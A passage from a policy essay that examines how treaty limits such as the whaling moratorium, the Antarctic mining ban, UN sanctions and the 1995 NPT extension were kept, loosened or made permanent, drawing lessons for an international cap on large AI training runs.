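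A written objection to the first renewal must reach the Canadian government by late December 2036. A party can also object in person at the last meeting before the term ends, so if the parties meet in the spring of 2037, one of them could block the renewal only weeks before the ban expires. Even if the agreement ends, the parties still have a general duty under the law of the sea to cooperate in conserving fish, but that duty doesn't ban fishing. They must also arrange an orderly transition if they create a new fisheries body for the area.

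## Limits that last until a majority votes to end them

A single objection could end the Arctic fishing ban in 2037. But lifting the ban on commercial whaling would take three-quarters of the votes cast, and no proposal to do so has come near that share.

### A pause with a review due by 1990

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in the Schedule, an annex to a 1946 treaty. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set the commercial limit for every whale stock at zero from the 1985–86 season. People call this decision the moratorium, which suggests a pause. Under the text, the Commission would assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and "consider modification of this provision". But the text set no end date, so the zero limits would stay if the members completed the review without agreeing on a change.

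Changing the whaling convention's Schedule, which sets catch limits, requires a three-quarters majority. A resolution needs only a simple majority but cannot change those limits (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). The three-quarters rule let just over a quarter of the voting governments block a ban until the 1982 vote, and it has since let the same share keep the ban in place.

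The scientific work took longer than planned, but by the early 1990s the Commission's Scientific Committee had devised a formula for setting catches that should not endanger a stock even if estimates of its size were badly wrong. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the Commission would not adopt the formula. A year later the members accepted it but refused to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection, and talks on that system broke down in 2006. The 1982 text obliged them only to consider other limits, so they were free to add a new condition after the scientists had finished the formula. The parties to an AI cap would have the same freedom if they promised only to "consider" raising it once experts judged larger models safe.

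### The votes since then

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| 2006 | Declare the moratorium no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% |
| 2024 | Affirm support for the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 76% |

Pro-whaling governments won their first majority in a quarter of a century in the 2006 vote, at a meeting in St Kitts, according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' press release published by Scoop. The vote changed no catch limit, because lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of the 65 votes. Even a simple majority rule might not have ended the ban that year. Japan narrowly lost a vote on a small coastal hunt at the same meeting, so at least some governments willing to criticize the ban would not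 vote for whaling itself.

In 2018 Japan proposed to reopen the hunting of abundant whale stocks and make the Schedule easier to amend. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) records that 75 of the 89 members attended. Japan needed three-quarters of the 68 votes cast, or 51, and got 27. That was less than half, so the proposal would also have failed under a simple-majority rule.

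The rule has a greater effect on what governments think is worth attempting. If the 32 governments that opposed the 2006 declaration all voted to keep the ban, lifting it would take 96 votes, more than the Commission's total membership. Any state may join, even a landlocked one, and both camps have recruited allies. But the whaling side has to recruit three new members for every one its opponents add.

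Supporters of whaling have therefore turned to resolutions, which need only a simple majority and could build pressure for a later change. The Animal Welfare Institute opposed a 2022 draft "aimed towards the lifting of the moratorium" (*2022*, 2022). In 2024 pro-whaling governments withdrew their drafts, and members instead passed a European Union resolution supporting the ban. Norway voted against it, Iceland abstained, and Japan no longer had a vote, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

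The International Whaling Commission's latest meeting ended in Hobart, Tasmania, on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, with four co-sponsors, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day. In *IWC70*, the campaign group OceanCare attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members and says that Antigua and Barbuda also tried and failed to block the Commission's budget. Supporters of a limit may need to defend its funding, which usually comes up for renewal even when the limit does not.

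The three-quarters rule also stops the Commission from tightening protection. Governments have campaigned since the 1990s for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In 2022 some pro-whaling governments stayed away from the session, so the Commission lacked the quorum to vote on the proposal. In 2024 the proposal fell just short of three-quarters of the vote, according to OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*. It failed again in Hobart, which taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) blames on a blockade.

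Indigenous hunters had the opposite problem, because their quotas expired every few years and renewing them took the same three-quarters majority. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the quota for bowhead whales that Native communities in Alaska and Russia depended on, and the Commission had to hold a special meeting that autumn to restore it. In 2018 the members agreed that the quotas should extend every six years if the hunts had not changed and scientists advised that the quotas would not harm the stock. They first used this procedure in 2024, for the six years from 2026, according to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*. The same voting rule had therefore let a minority keep the commercial ban in place and also cut off a hunt that most members supported, because the ban continued by default while the quotas expired.

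### Ways round the ban

The whaling treaty gave governments that disliked the moratorium three ways to escape it without winning a vote.

A member that objects to a Schedule change within 90 days is exempt from it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in 1982. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut the Japanese fishing fleet's access to American waters. Iceland did not object in time, so it left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that had much the same effect as an objection.

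The treaty also lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many whales may be killed. According to Digital Journal, Japan used these permits to kill hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic and the North Pacific, and sold the meat. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan stopped for a season and then began a smaller programme.

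Finally, a member can leave. Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave, three months after losing the vote on its plan. It left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It gave up the Antarctic hunt because the treaty that allowed the research permits no longer applied to it.

The whaling moratorium has stood for forty years, but it isn't permanent in practice if the states that matter most are those that most want to hunt. Those states didn't have the votes to lift the ban, so they opted out. Norway was never bound by it, Iceland has an exemption, and Japan has left the International Whaling Commission.

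Even so, the ban has probably saved many whales. Whalers killed more than ten thousand a year around 1980, while the three remaining whaling states now kill roughly a thousand between them. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped its commercial hunt in 1987. A limit with exemptions still helps whales because each whale spared is a gain. It would do less for AI if the danger came from the single largest training run, since one exempt developer could carry that out alone.

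### Antarctica and the year 2048

The Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement adopted in 1991, bans mining in Antarctica. Article 7, which is one sentence long, prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". People often mistakenly describe it as a fifty-year ban that will expire in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the mistake to Article 25, which deals with reviews of the whole agreement.

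The rules depend on the consultative parties, the states that take part in governing Antarctica. There were 26 of them when the Protocol was adopted, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Until January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, removing the ban requires all the current consultative parties to agree. From then on, any one of them can call a review conference. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) sets out what would have to happen next:

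1. A majority of all the parties must adopt the amendment, including three-quarters of the original 26, which means twenty of them.
2. The amendment must come with a binding legal regime for mining, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. The regime must also protect the position of states that claim, or dispute claims to, Antarctic territory.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify the amendment, including all of the original 26.

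Each of the original 26 consultative parties can still veto a formal change after 2048, but states that became consultative parties later, such as Ukraine and Bulgaria, lose their veto.

Opponents of most limits only have to win a vote to remove them, but opponents of the Antarctic mining ban must also negotiate a detailed mining treaty to replace it. Governments negotiated such a treaty once before, spending six years on an Antarctic minerals convention that they adopted in 1988. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign it. France soon joined him in calling for a ban, and the convention never took effect. A second attempt would also risk a key country refusing to sign.

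Article 25 also lets any party give notice that it is leaving the Protocol if a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment has not entered into force within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice, so the earliest exit by this route is around 2053.

This weakens the veto. Suppose that in 2048 twenty of the original 26 states vote to allow regulated mining and Australia refuses to ratify. The ban stays in force, but from 2051 any state that wants to mine can give notice and leave. To keep the ban effective, its supporters would need to stop the amendment from being adopted, which takes seven of the 26. The environmental coalition ASOC, in *Introducing the Protocol*, calls the bar for change "extremely high" and thinks a change in 2048 very unlikely. That is a fair reading of the amendment rules, but states that want to mine would find it easier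 to overcome a block that needs seven states than a veto that any one state can use.

A dissatisfied state still cannot leave on its own under the clause, because it can withdraw only if many other states have adopted an amendment. Japan, by contrast, could leave the whaling treaty by giving six months' notice.

Nobody has tested these rules yet. At their 2016 meeting, the treaty parties passed a resolution stating that the Protocol does not expire in 2048, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. In 2023 they repeated this in a declaration. They also changed how the treaty secretariat's website describes the mining ban, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023). If governments and mining companies believe the myth that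 the ban ends in 2048, they may prepare for that year, which could create the pressure that the parties want to avoid.

Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* criticizes officials who correct the myth for usually not mentioning that the ban can come under pressure after 2048. Russia has already surveyed the seabed off Antarctica for signs of oil and gas and describes the work as research, which Article 7 allows. But mining there would be extremely expensive, and no company has had to close a mine because of the Protocol. The ban's record since 1998 shows that a demanding rule can last when nobody has much reason to challenge it. That is weak evidence that a cap would last if it held back some of the world's richest companies from the start.

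### The reverse veto

A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ending a decision usually takes a new one that meets the same requirements. So if the Council imposes sanctions with no end date, any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them. The legal scholar David Caron analysed this "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. He proposed that the resolution creating a measure include an easier way to end it.

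The embargo on Iraq made the problem obvious. The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, it tied the embargo's removal to disarmament and other demands and scheduled a review every sixty days. If the members disagreed at a review, the sanctions continued.

The conditions were vague enough for governments to read them differently. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995) points to a reference to "all other relevant resolutions", which some members took to include a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people. That resolution had no precise test for compliance, so each permanent member could decide for itself what Iraq still had to do. The sanctions could not change until all five were satisfied.

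By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, while American officials suggested that it might last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Two UN humanitarian coordinators for Iraq resigned in protest at the embargo's effects on civilians. The Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group critical of the sanctions, held the United States and Britain especially responsible because they used their vetoes to prolong the sanctions, though it also blamed the Iraqi government.

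The embargo ended in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Iraq's government. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had obstructed UN inspectors for years and could not prove that it had destroyed the weapons, so the governments that kept the sanctions had some grounds for suspicion. But if each veto holder interprets the condition for relaxing a limit for itself, they may never all agree that it has been met, even when it has. Proving that a large AI model is safe would probably be harder than proving that a weapons stockpile is gone.

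Other Council members learned from the embargo while it was still in force, and from 2000 they insisted on time limits for several new sanctions. An arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea ran for twelve months and lapsed in 2001, after the two countries had signed a peace agreement. Some of the 2001 sanctions on Liberia also had a one-year limit. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, described the shift as the end of unlimited sanctions. Under a time limit, one permanent member can use its veto to end sanctions rather than to keep them, just as one EU government can end most of the bloc's sanctions on Russia by refusing to renew them.

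The Council still has some open-ended sanctions, including those on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored them, and the panel closed a month later when its mandate expired. Russia had also wanted an end date for the sanctions themselves, but adding one would have required the agreement of all five permanent members, and the sanctions stayed in force without one. This is a reason to check that the mandate and budget of an AI cap's inspectors last as long as the cap.

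### How the sanctions on Iran came back

The reverse veto was a deliberate part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where it worked through the vote described earlier on whether to continue the sanctions relief.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, breaks this kind of clause into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must show, and how long it takes. Any state in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council that it believed another participant was seriously failing to keep its commitments. Six earlier resolutions would then apply again unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. The state needed only to believe there was a serious failure, and Galbraith thought this standard protected against arbitrary use "with little room to spare". If no state used the clause within ten years, the relief would become permanent.

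The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the clause two years later. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant because it had quit, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still participants, and on 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach. Their power to do so would have expired less than two months later. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed by the same margin. The old sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

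The default decided the outcome. The resolution to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto and the sanctions returned. Under the normal procedure, the three European governments would have needed a resolution to restore the sanctions. Even if all nine opponents of continued relief had voted for it, Russia or China could have vetoed it and kept the relief in place.

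The ten-year limit also affected the timing. The Europeans offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in and resumed talks with the United States, but they would lose the power if they waited beyond October. The deadline put pressure on both sides, but they didn't reach a deal.

The restored sanctions have no end date, so lifting them again needs a new resolution that all five permanent members of the Council accept. Two of those members, Russia and China, join Iran in refusing to recognize the sanctions. All three argue that the Europeans had no right to use the clause and that the sanctions are void. A clause can set the legal default, but it can't make a state comply if that state rejects the way others used it.

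### Trade bans that votes have loosened

Members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) have repeatedly loosened trade bans, even though doing so takes a two-thirds majority of those voting. A supermajority requirement therefore does not necessarily make a limit permanent, although the whaling moratorium might suggest that it does.

CITES puts the most threatened species in Appendix I and generally bans international commercial trade in them. Species in Appendix II can be traded with permits. A country that wants to relax a ban can propose moving a species, or just its own population of that species, from Appendix I to Appendix II.

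The vicuña, a small relative of the llama, went into Appendix I in 1975 after hunters almost wiped it out for its wool. Its numbers recovered, and from 1987 the members moved one population after another to Appendix II so that Andean communities could sell wool shorn from live animals. They also relaxed the rules for the American alligator and several populations of Nile crocodile.

Elephants were far more controversial. The members put all African elephants in Appendix I in 1989 to stop the ivory trade. In 1997 they moved the populations of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II on strict conditions, and South Africa's followed in 2000. These votes allowed two sales of stockpiled ivory, about 50 tonnes to Japan in 1999 and about 100 tonnes to Japan and China in 2008. Since then the members have rejected proposals for further sales, partly because poaching rose sharply after the second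 one.

The lower threshold probably explains little of the difference from whaling. In the earlier example with twenty evenly divided parties, replacing a three-quarters rule with a two-thirds rule raises the chance of a successful vote only from 2 percent to 6 percent. CITES also covers whales, and its members have kept the large whales in Appendix I, in line with the moratorium. In 1997, at the same conference that relaxed the rules on elephants, Norway proposed moving some stocks of minke whale to Appendix II. More members voted for the proposal than against it, but it fell short of two-thirds. The conference and the voting rule were the same for both animals, so the different results must have come from the proposals and what governments thought of them.

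One difference is that southern African countries asked for limited sales from particular herds, with checks on the buyers. A government could agree to that without giving up the ban elsewhere. Even so, small requests do not always succeed. The IWC could also allow a catch from a single stock, but Japan asked for a modest coastal quota year after year without getting one.

Opponents' reasons probably matter more. Most CITES members accept trade in a species if it doesn't threaten the species' survival, so evidence that a population has recovered can win votes. Australia and several other anti-whaling governments oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are. If lifting an AI cap required a supermajority, better evidence of safety could win over a blocking minority that was worried about specific dangers, but not one that objected to more powerful AI in principle.

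## How temporary limits have been made permanent

The limits on whaling and Antarctic mining had no end date from the start. In other cases, governments agreed to a temporary limit and later made it permanent. The largest example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It lets five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and every other party promises never to acquire them. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote.

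### A decision scheduled 25 years ahead

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to have unlimited duration, but several American allies objected. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes a German official who worried that it would hold back German industry, and an Italian delegate who compared permanence to "an iron corset" for future generations. Italy proposed that the treaty renew automatically at the end of each term, except for governments that had given six months' notice that they were leaving. The Soviet Union rejected this because it would make leaving too easy.

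Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, points out that if governments thought the treaty might end on a known date, they would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons immediately afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly worries that developers who expect a fixed-term AI agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare.

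The compromise, Article X.2, required a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force. There, a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". They could not end the treaty immediately, but they could extend it for one final fixed period.

Article X.2 did not specify a default if the conference failed to decide. In 1988, India (not a party) and Nigeria (a party) spoke as if the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham argued that it would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. He noted that Egypt had accepted the article in 1968 only on the understanding that it could not end the treaty after 25 years. Graham was general counsel of the US arms control agency and later lobbied other governments for indefinite extension, so he was not neutral. But he found that no country in the negotiations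 had argued that the treaty would simply end, which makes his reading the more convincing one.

Article X.2 also made it much easier to extend the treaty than to amend it. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same states must then ratify it, and it binds only the parties that do. In 1995, an extension needed the votes of 90 of the 178 parties and no ratification, and it also bound the states that had opposed it.

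### Five options with different defaults

On 1 April 1995, two weeks before the NPT Review Conference, the South African diplomat Peter Goosen showed Deputy President Thabo Mbeki a chart of five options. Du Preez, who was at the meeting, lists them in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). The options differed mainly in what would happen if a later conference could not agree.

| Option | If a later conference cannot agree | Main support in 1995 |
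|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues | Canada's draft, with 111 sponsors by the end |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends when the period does | Nigeria, at first |
| Rolling periods, with a vote needed to stop | The treaty continues for another period | Indonesia and 13 others, for 25-year periods |
| Rolling periods, with a vote needed to continue | The treaty ends | South African diplomats, until April |
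| Periods with conditions attached | It depends on the conditions | No formal proposal |

The two rolling options could easily produce opposite results from the same vote. Suppose that at a later conference 80 of the 178 parties vote to continue the treaty, 40 vote to stop it, and 58 abstain or stay away. If either choice needs a majority of all the parties, which is 90 votes, the treaty ends under the rule that requires a vote to continue and survives under the rule that requires a vote to stop.

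South Africa's government lawyers preferred rolling periods, with a vote to continue between one period and the next. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) reports their argument that, without some such step, rolling periods would be no different from an indefinite extension. Goosen's team had privately promoted this option for months, partly because it would let South Africa mediate between the two camps. Mbeki rejected it because he thought the treaty too important to put at risk. He told the diplomats to support indefinite extension along with a set of disarmament principles, which Goosen and du Preez drafted overnight.

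### Counting the supporters

Of the 116 states that spoke in the conference's opening debate, about 80 backed indefinite extension in some form, ten opposed it and seven supported alternatives, according to *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995). Canada then collected signatures for a one-sentence draft that extended the treaty indefinitely. The draft had 65 signatures on 1 May, reached a legal majority of 90 on 4 May, and had 103 by the deadline the next day. Some supporters, including Australia and Sweden, had held back from signing because they feared that an early majority would cut short the talks on disarmament.

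du Preez doubts that all these signatures would have turned into votes. Many signatories belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and some of them admitted privately that they had no instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups that surveyed the delegations' statements counted only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, and about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided. du Preez served in the South African delegation and Rauf in the Canadian one, so neither is a neutral witness.

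The method of voting could have mattered. Some governments, including supporters of indefinite extension, wanted a secret ballot, and the conference never decided whether to hold one. Staff prepared for both secret and open votes, according to UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), an account by the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka. He thought the result of a vote was uncertain because many signatories of Canada's draft also liked a rival draft from Mexico. But Mexico's draft also extended the treaty indefinitely, and differed only in adding recommendations on disarmament. A majority for indefinite extension in some form therefore seems likely, even if a majority for Canada's one-sentence draft was less certain.

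The opponents never united behind an alternative. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress towards Israel joining the treaty, Venezuela had its own version of a rolling extension, and Indonesia and Iran wanted rolling periods but had not agreed on their length. By the time non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April, the conference was already in its second week. Rauf and Johnson think that a 25-year rolling extension might have won wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier.

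### What the reluctant states received

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote, because a public split could weaken the treaty even as it became permanent. An interview in Welsh (2016) describes the mood of many delegations as a desire for "an indefinite extension plus". South Africa's principles offered a way to supply the "plus". Dhanapala used them as the basis for negotiations among about 25 delegations, which produced three linked decisions. NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* reprints them:

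- The parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it. These meetings would discuss how to carry out the treaty as well as procedure.
- They adopted principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
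- Since a majority favoured it, the treaty would continue in force indefinitely.

Only the extension was legally binding. The other two decisions were political promises, and breaking them would not undo the extension.

The nuclear-weapon states had also made some concessions in advance. The United States dropped its demand for a clause allowing countries to leave the planned test ban after ten years, and Britain and France gave up a proposed exception for some tests. Even so, Dhanapala describes the campaign for indefinite extension as a "lowest cost strategy", because its leaders offered nothing new on most other issues.

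Fourteen Arab states proposed a separate resolution that named Israel, which had not joined the treaty and had nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. The United States refused to single Israel out. After talks that reached President Clinton in Moscow, the two sides settled on a milder text that called on all states in the Middle East "without exception" to join the treaty, and to work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it, which gave it more weight. Rauf and Johnson call the resolution the least that the Arab states would accept in return for not opposing the extension.

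The final meeting began on 11 May, after a last-minute dispute with Iran over the wording on the Middle East. Dhanapala told delegates that no vote was needed because a majority clearly existed, and asked if anyone objected. Nobody did, and the conference adopted all three decisions at once. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Syria declared only afterwards that it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined. Malaysia denied that there was a consensus and said that a secret ballot would have ended differently. Jordan still preferred rolling periods but had deferred to the majority.

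According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, "there was a consensus that a majority existed". This put the burden of acting on the opponents. Any of them could have forced a vote by objecting, but it would have had to object publicly, would probably have lost, and might also have wrecked the concessions.

### The complaint about lost leverage

Malaysia argued on the same day that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states a free hand. It had co-sponsored the proposal for rolling 25-year periods. It thought these would have kept the treaty in force indefinitely in practice and given the other parties a legal basis for judging progress on disarmament.

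Later events partly supported the complaint. The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) records that China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the decision, and that France announced up to eight more tests in June. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The talks on fissile material have not begun, and Israel still has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

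The strengthened reviews have not made up for this. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences all failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failures to disputes over a Middle East conference, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and Iran. An early 2026 draft included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Negotiators removed or weakened that language in later drafts, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

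du Preez accepts that permanence eroded the leverage in Article X.2. His reply is that under rolling 25-year periods, the next decision would have fallen to the 2022 conference, where the parties might have been unable to agree on another term. On this view, the lost leverage was a fair price for removing that risk.

The reply works better against a rolling extension that requires a vote to continue, because a deadlock in 2022 could then have ended the treaty. But under the proposal Indonesia submitted, the treaty would have continued automatically unless a majority voted to stop it, so a deadlock would not have ended it. Even a vote to continue would have needed only about 96 of the 191 parties. The 2022 conference failed because it worked by consensus, which let Russia alone block the final document.

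Periodic votes on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have given states without nuclear weapons less leverage than it might seem. Most of these states benefit from the treaty because it also keeps their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons, so a threat to end it over slow disarmament would have been hard to believe. The votes would probably have won them more concessions like those of 1995, but with some risk that a dispute over another subject would end the treaty.

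Each party can still withdraw on three months' notice, and Dhanapala warned that broken promises could drive some to do so. By the 2026 conference, only North Korea had announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003, and other parties dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

### From a two-year pause to a ban on dumping

The 1972 London Convention regulates dumping waste at sea. It banned dumping highly radioactive waste from the start but let governments issue permits for less radioactive kinds. Britain and a few other European states were sinking drums of this less radioactive waste in the Atlantic, and Japan planned to do the same in the Pacific. In February 1983 the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru proposed a complete ban. The parties instead voted 19 to 6 for a Spanish resolution that called for a two-year halt while scientists reviewed the risks.

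The resolution was not legally binding. Britain had voted against it and still planned to dump waste that summer, but the seamen's union and other transport unions refused to handle it. Without their boycott, the pause might have failed in its first year.

The scientific review judged the risks from past dumping to be very small. But when the two years ended in 1985, the parties voted 25 to 6 to continue the halt until they had also studied the legal, economic and social aspects of dumping. This resolution had no end date, so governments that wanted to dump waste now had to act to end the halt. As with whaling, governments responded to reassuring scientific findings by raising new questions rather than ending the pause.

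In 1993 a Russian report revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped radioactive waste for decades, including submarine reactors. That October the Russian navy dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan, drawing loud protests from Japan. Japan and the United States, which had opposed the 1983 resolution, now supported a ban. In November the parties voted for it by 37 to 0, with Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstaining.

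The parties could make the ban binding by amending an annex, which takes a two-thirds majority. Such an amendment applies after 100 days to every party that has not formally refused it. Silence counts as consent, as it does in tacit renewal, but here the consent is to a new rule. Britain, France, Belgium and China had not voted for the ban, but they did not refuse it before the deadline. Only Russia refused, and it accepted the ban in 2005.

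Every 25 years, the parties must complete a scientific study and reconsider the ban. Unlike at the NPT's 1995 conference, they do not have to decide how long the ban will last. The first review was due in 2019, and the ban continues.

### Russia's frozen assets

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. The freeze was part of a set of sanctions that expired every six months unless all 27 governments agreed to renew them. Hungary had repeatedly threatened to refuse, so Russia could hope to recover the money.

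On 12 December 2025 the EU changed the rule by adopting a regulation under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows economic measures during severe difficulties and requires only a qualified majority, which is at least fifteen governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The regulation passed although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. It forbids returning the assets until Russia has ended the war and paid reparations, and until returning them would no longer threaten serious harm to Europe's economy.

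Before this change, the freeze would have expired unless it was renewed. It now stays in place until the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes ending it and a qualified majority votes to do so.

Critics raised three main legal objections. Sanctions belong to foreign policy, where the EU's treaties require unanimity, so using an economic clause looked like a way around Hungary's veto. The EU had also used Article 122 for emergencies such as the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, and a freeze almost four years old was hard to describe as a response to a sudden emergency. Finally, the article gives the European Parliament no vote. The Commission answered that returning the money would help Russia continue a war that was damaging Europe's economy, so preventing its return was an economic measure. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted in favour but declared that their votes did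 not commit them to any particular use of the assets.

The European Commission wanted to use the frozen Russian assets to fund a large loan to Ukraine, but Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia won in court. On 19 December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead and left the assets frozen. Part of the loan plan still needed unanimity. Hungary held that part up in February 2026 in a dispute over a Russian oil pipeline, but it could no longer block the freeze.

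Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court in December 2025, and in early 2026 it challenged the regulation before the EU's General Court. If EU judges decided that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis, the freeze would again depend on unanimous renewal every six months. A limit made permanent through a disputed procedure can therefore become temporary again if a court rejects that procedure.

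### What made the changes possible

Extending the NPT and the EU's asset freeze indefinitely required less agreement than creating them. Every NPT party had ratified the treaty separately, but 90 of them could make it permanent for all. The EU needed unanimity to impose the asset freeze but only a qualified majority to extend it indefinitely. The whaling convention's three-quarters rule does not make prolonging a limit easier than creating one. The London Convention's parties began and prolonged the halt on dumping by majority vote, although a binding ban required a two-thirds majority.

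A known date also helped supporters organize. Canada drew up a list of 74 undecided or wavering states and lobbied them in the two months before the NPT conference. The dumping resolution was due to expire in 1985, so the parties had to make a decision. The EU acted seven weeks before its sanctions were next due for renewal.

Arab and non-aligned states won promises in 1995, while Hungary and Slovakia got nothing for accepting the freeze. The difference probably reflects what the losing states could do next. An unhappy party could leave the NPT, and a large group leaving could have ruined the treaty, so the majority had reason to offer concessions. Hungary could not escape the regulation without leaving the EU.

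A limit is also easier to make permanent when few of those voting still want to do what it forbids. In these cases, permanence changed little in what most governments were doing. Germany and Italy had resisted an unlimited NPT in the 1960s, but by 1995 they had lived without nuclear weapons for 25 years. Onderco attributes their change of position partly to American security guarantees and partly to a growing distaste for the weapons. The Western European governments that used to dump radioactive waste in the Atlantic had not done so since 1982, and Russia had been without access to its frozen money since 2022.

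These attempts all succeeded, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. New START lapsed even though its expiry date was well known and it had years of settled practice behind it. It had only two parties, so neither could outvote the other.

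## What draft AI agreements say about ending

Like New START, the most detailed draft of an AI treaty would let two governments block each other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning large training runs and having inspectors track AI chips to enforce the ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe to do so. Any state could join the agreement, but an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run it by consensus.

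### A ban that two governments can lift

The agreement would have unlimited duration. The Council could amend it by consensus, while other parties could only make recommendations. Every three years the Council would invite all the parties to a review conference, which would have no power to change the text. If the conference ended without agreement, the ban would continue. This is a vote-to-end design in which only the Council's two members vote. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the ban.

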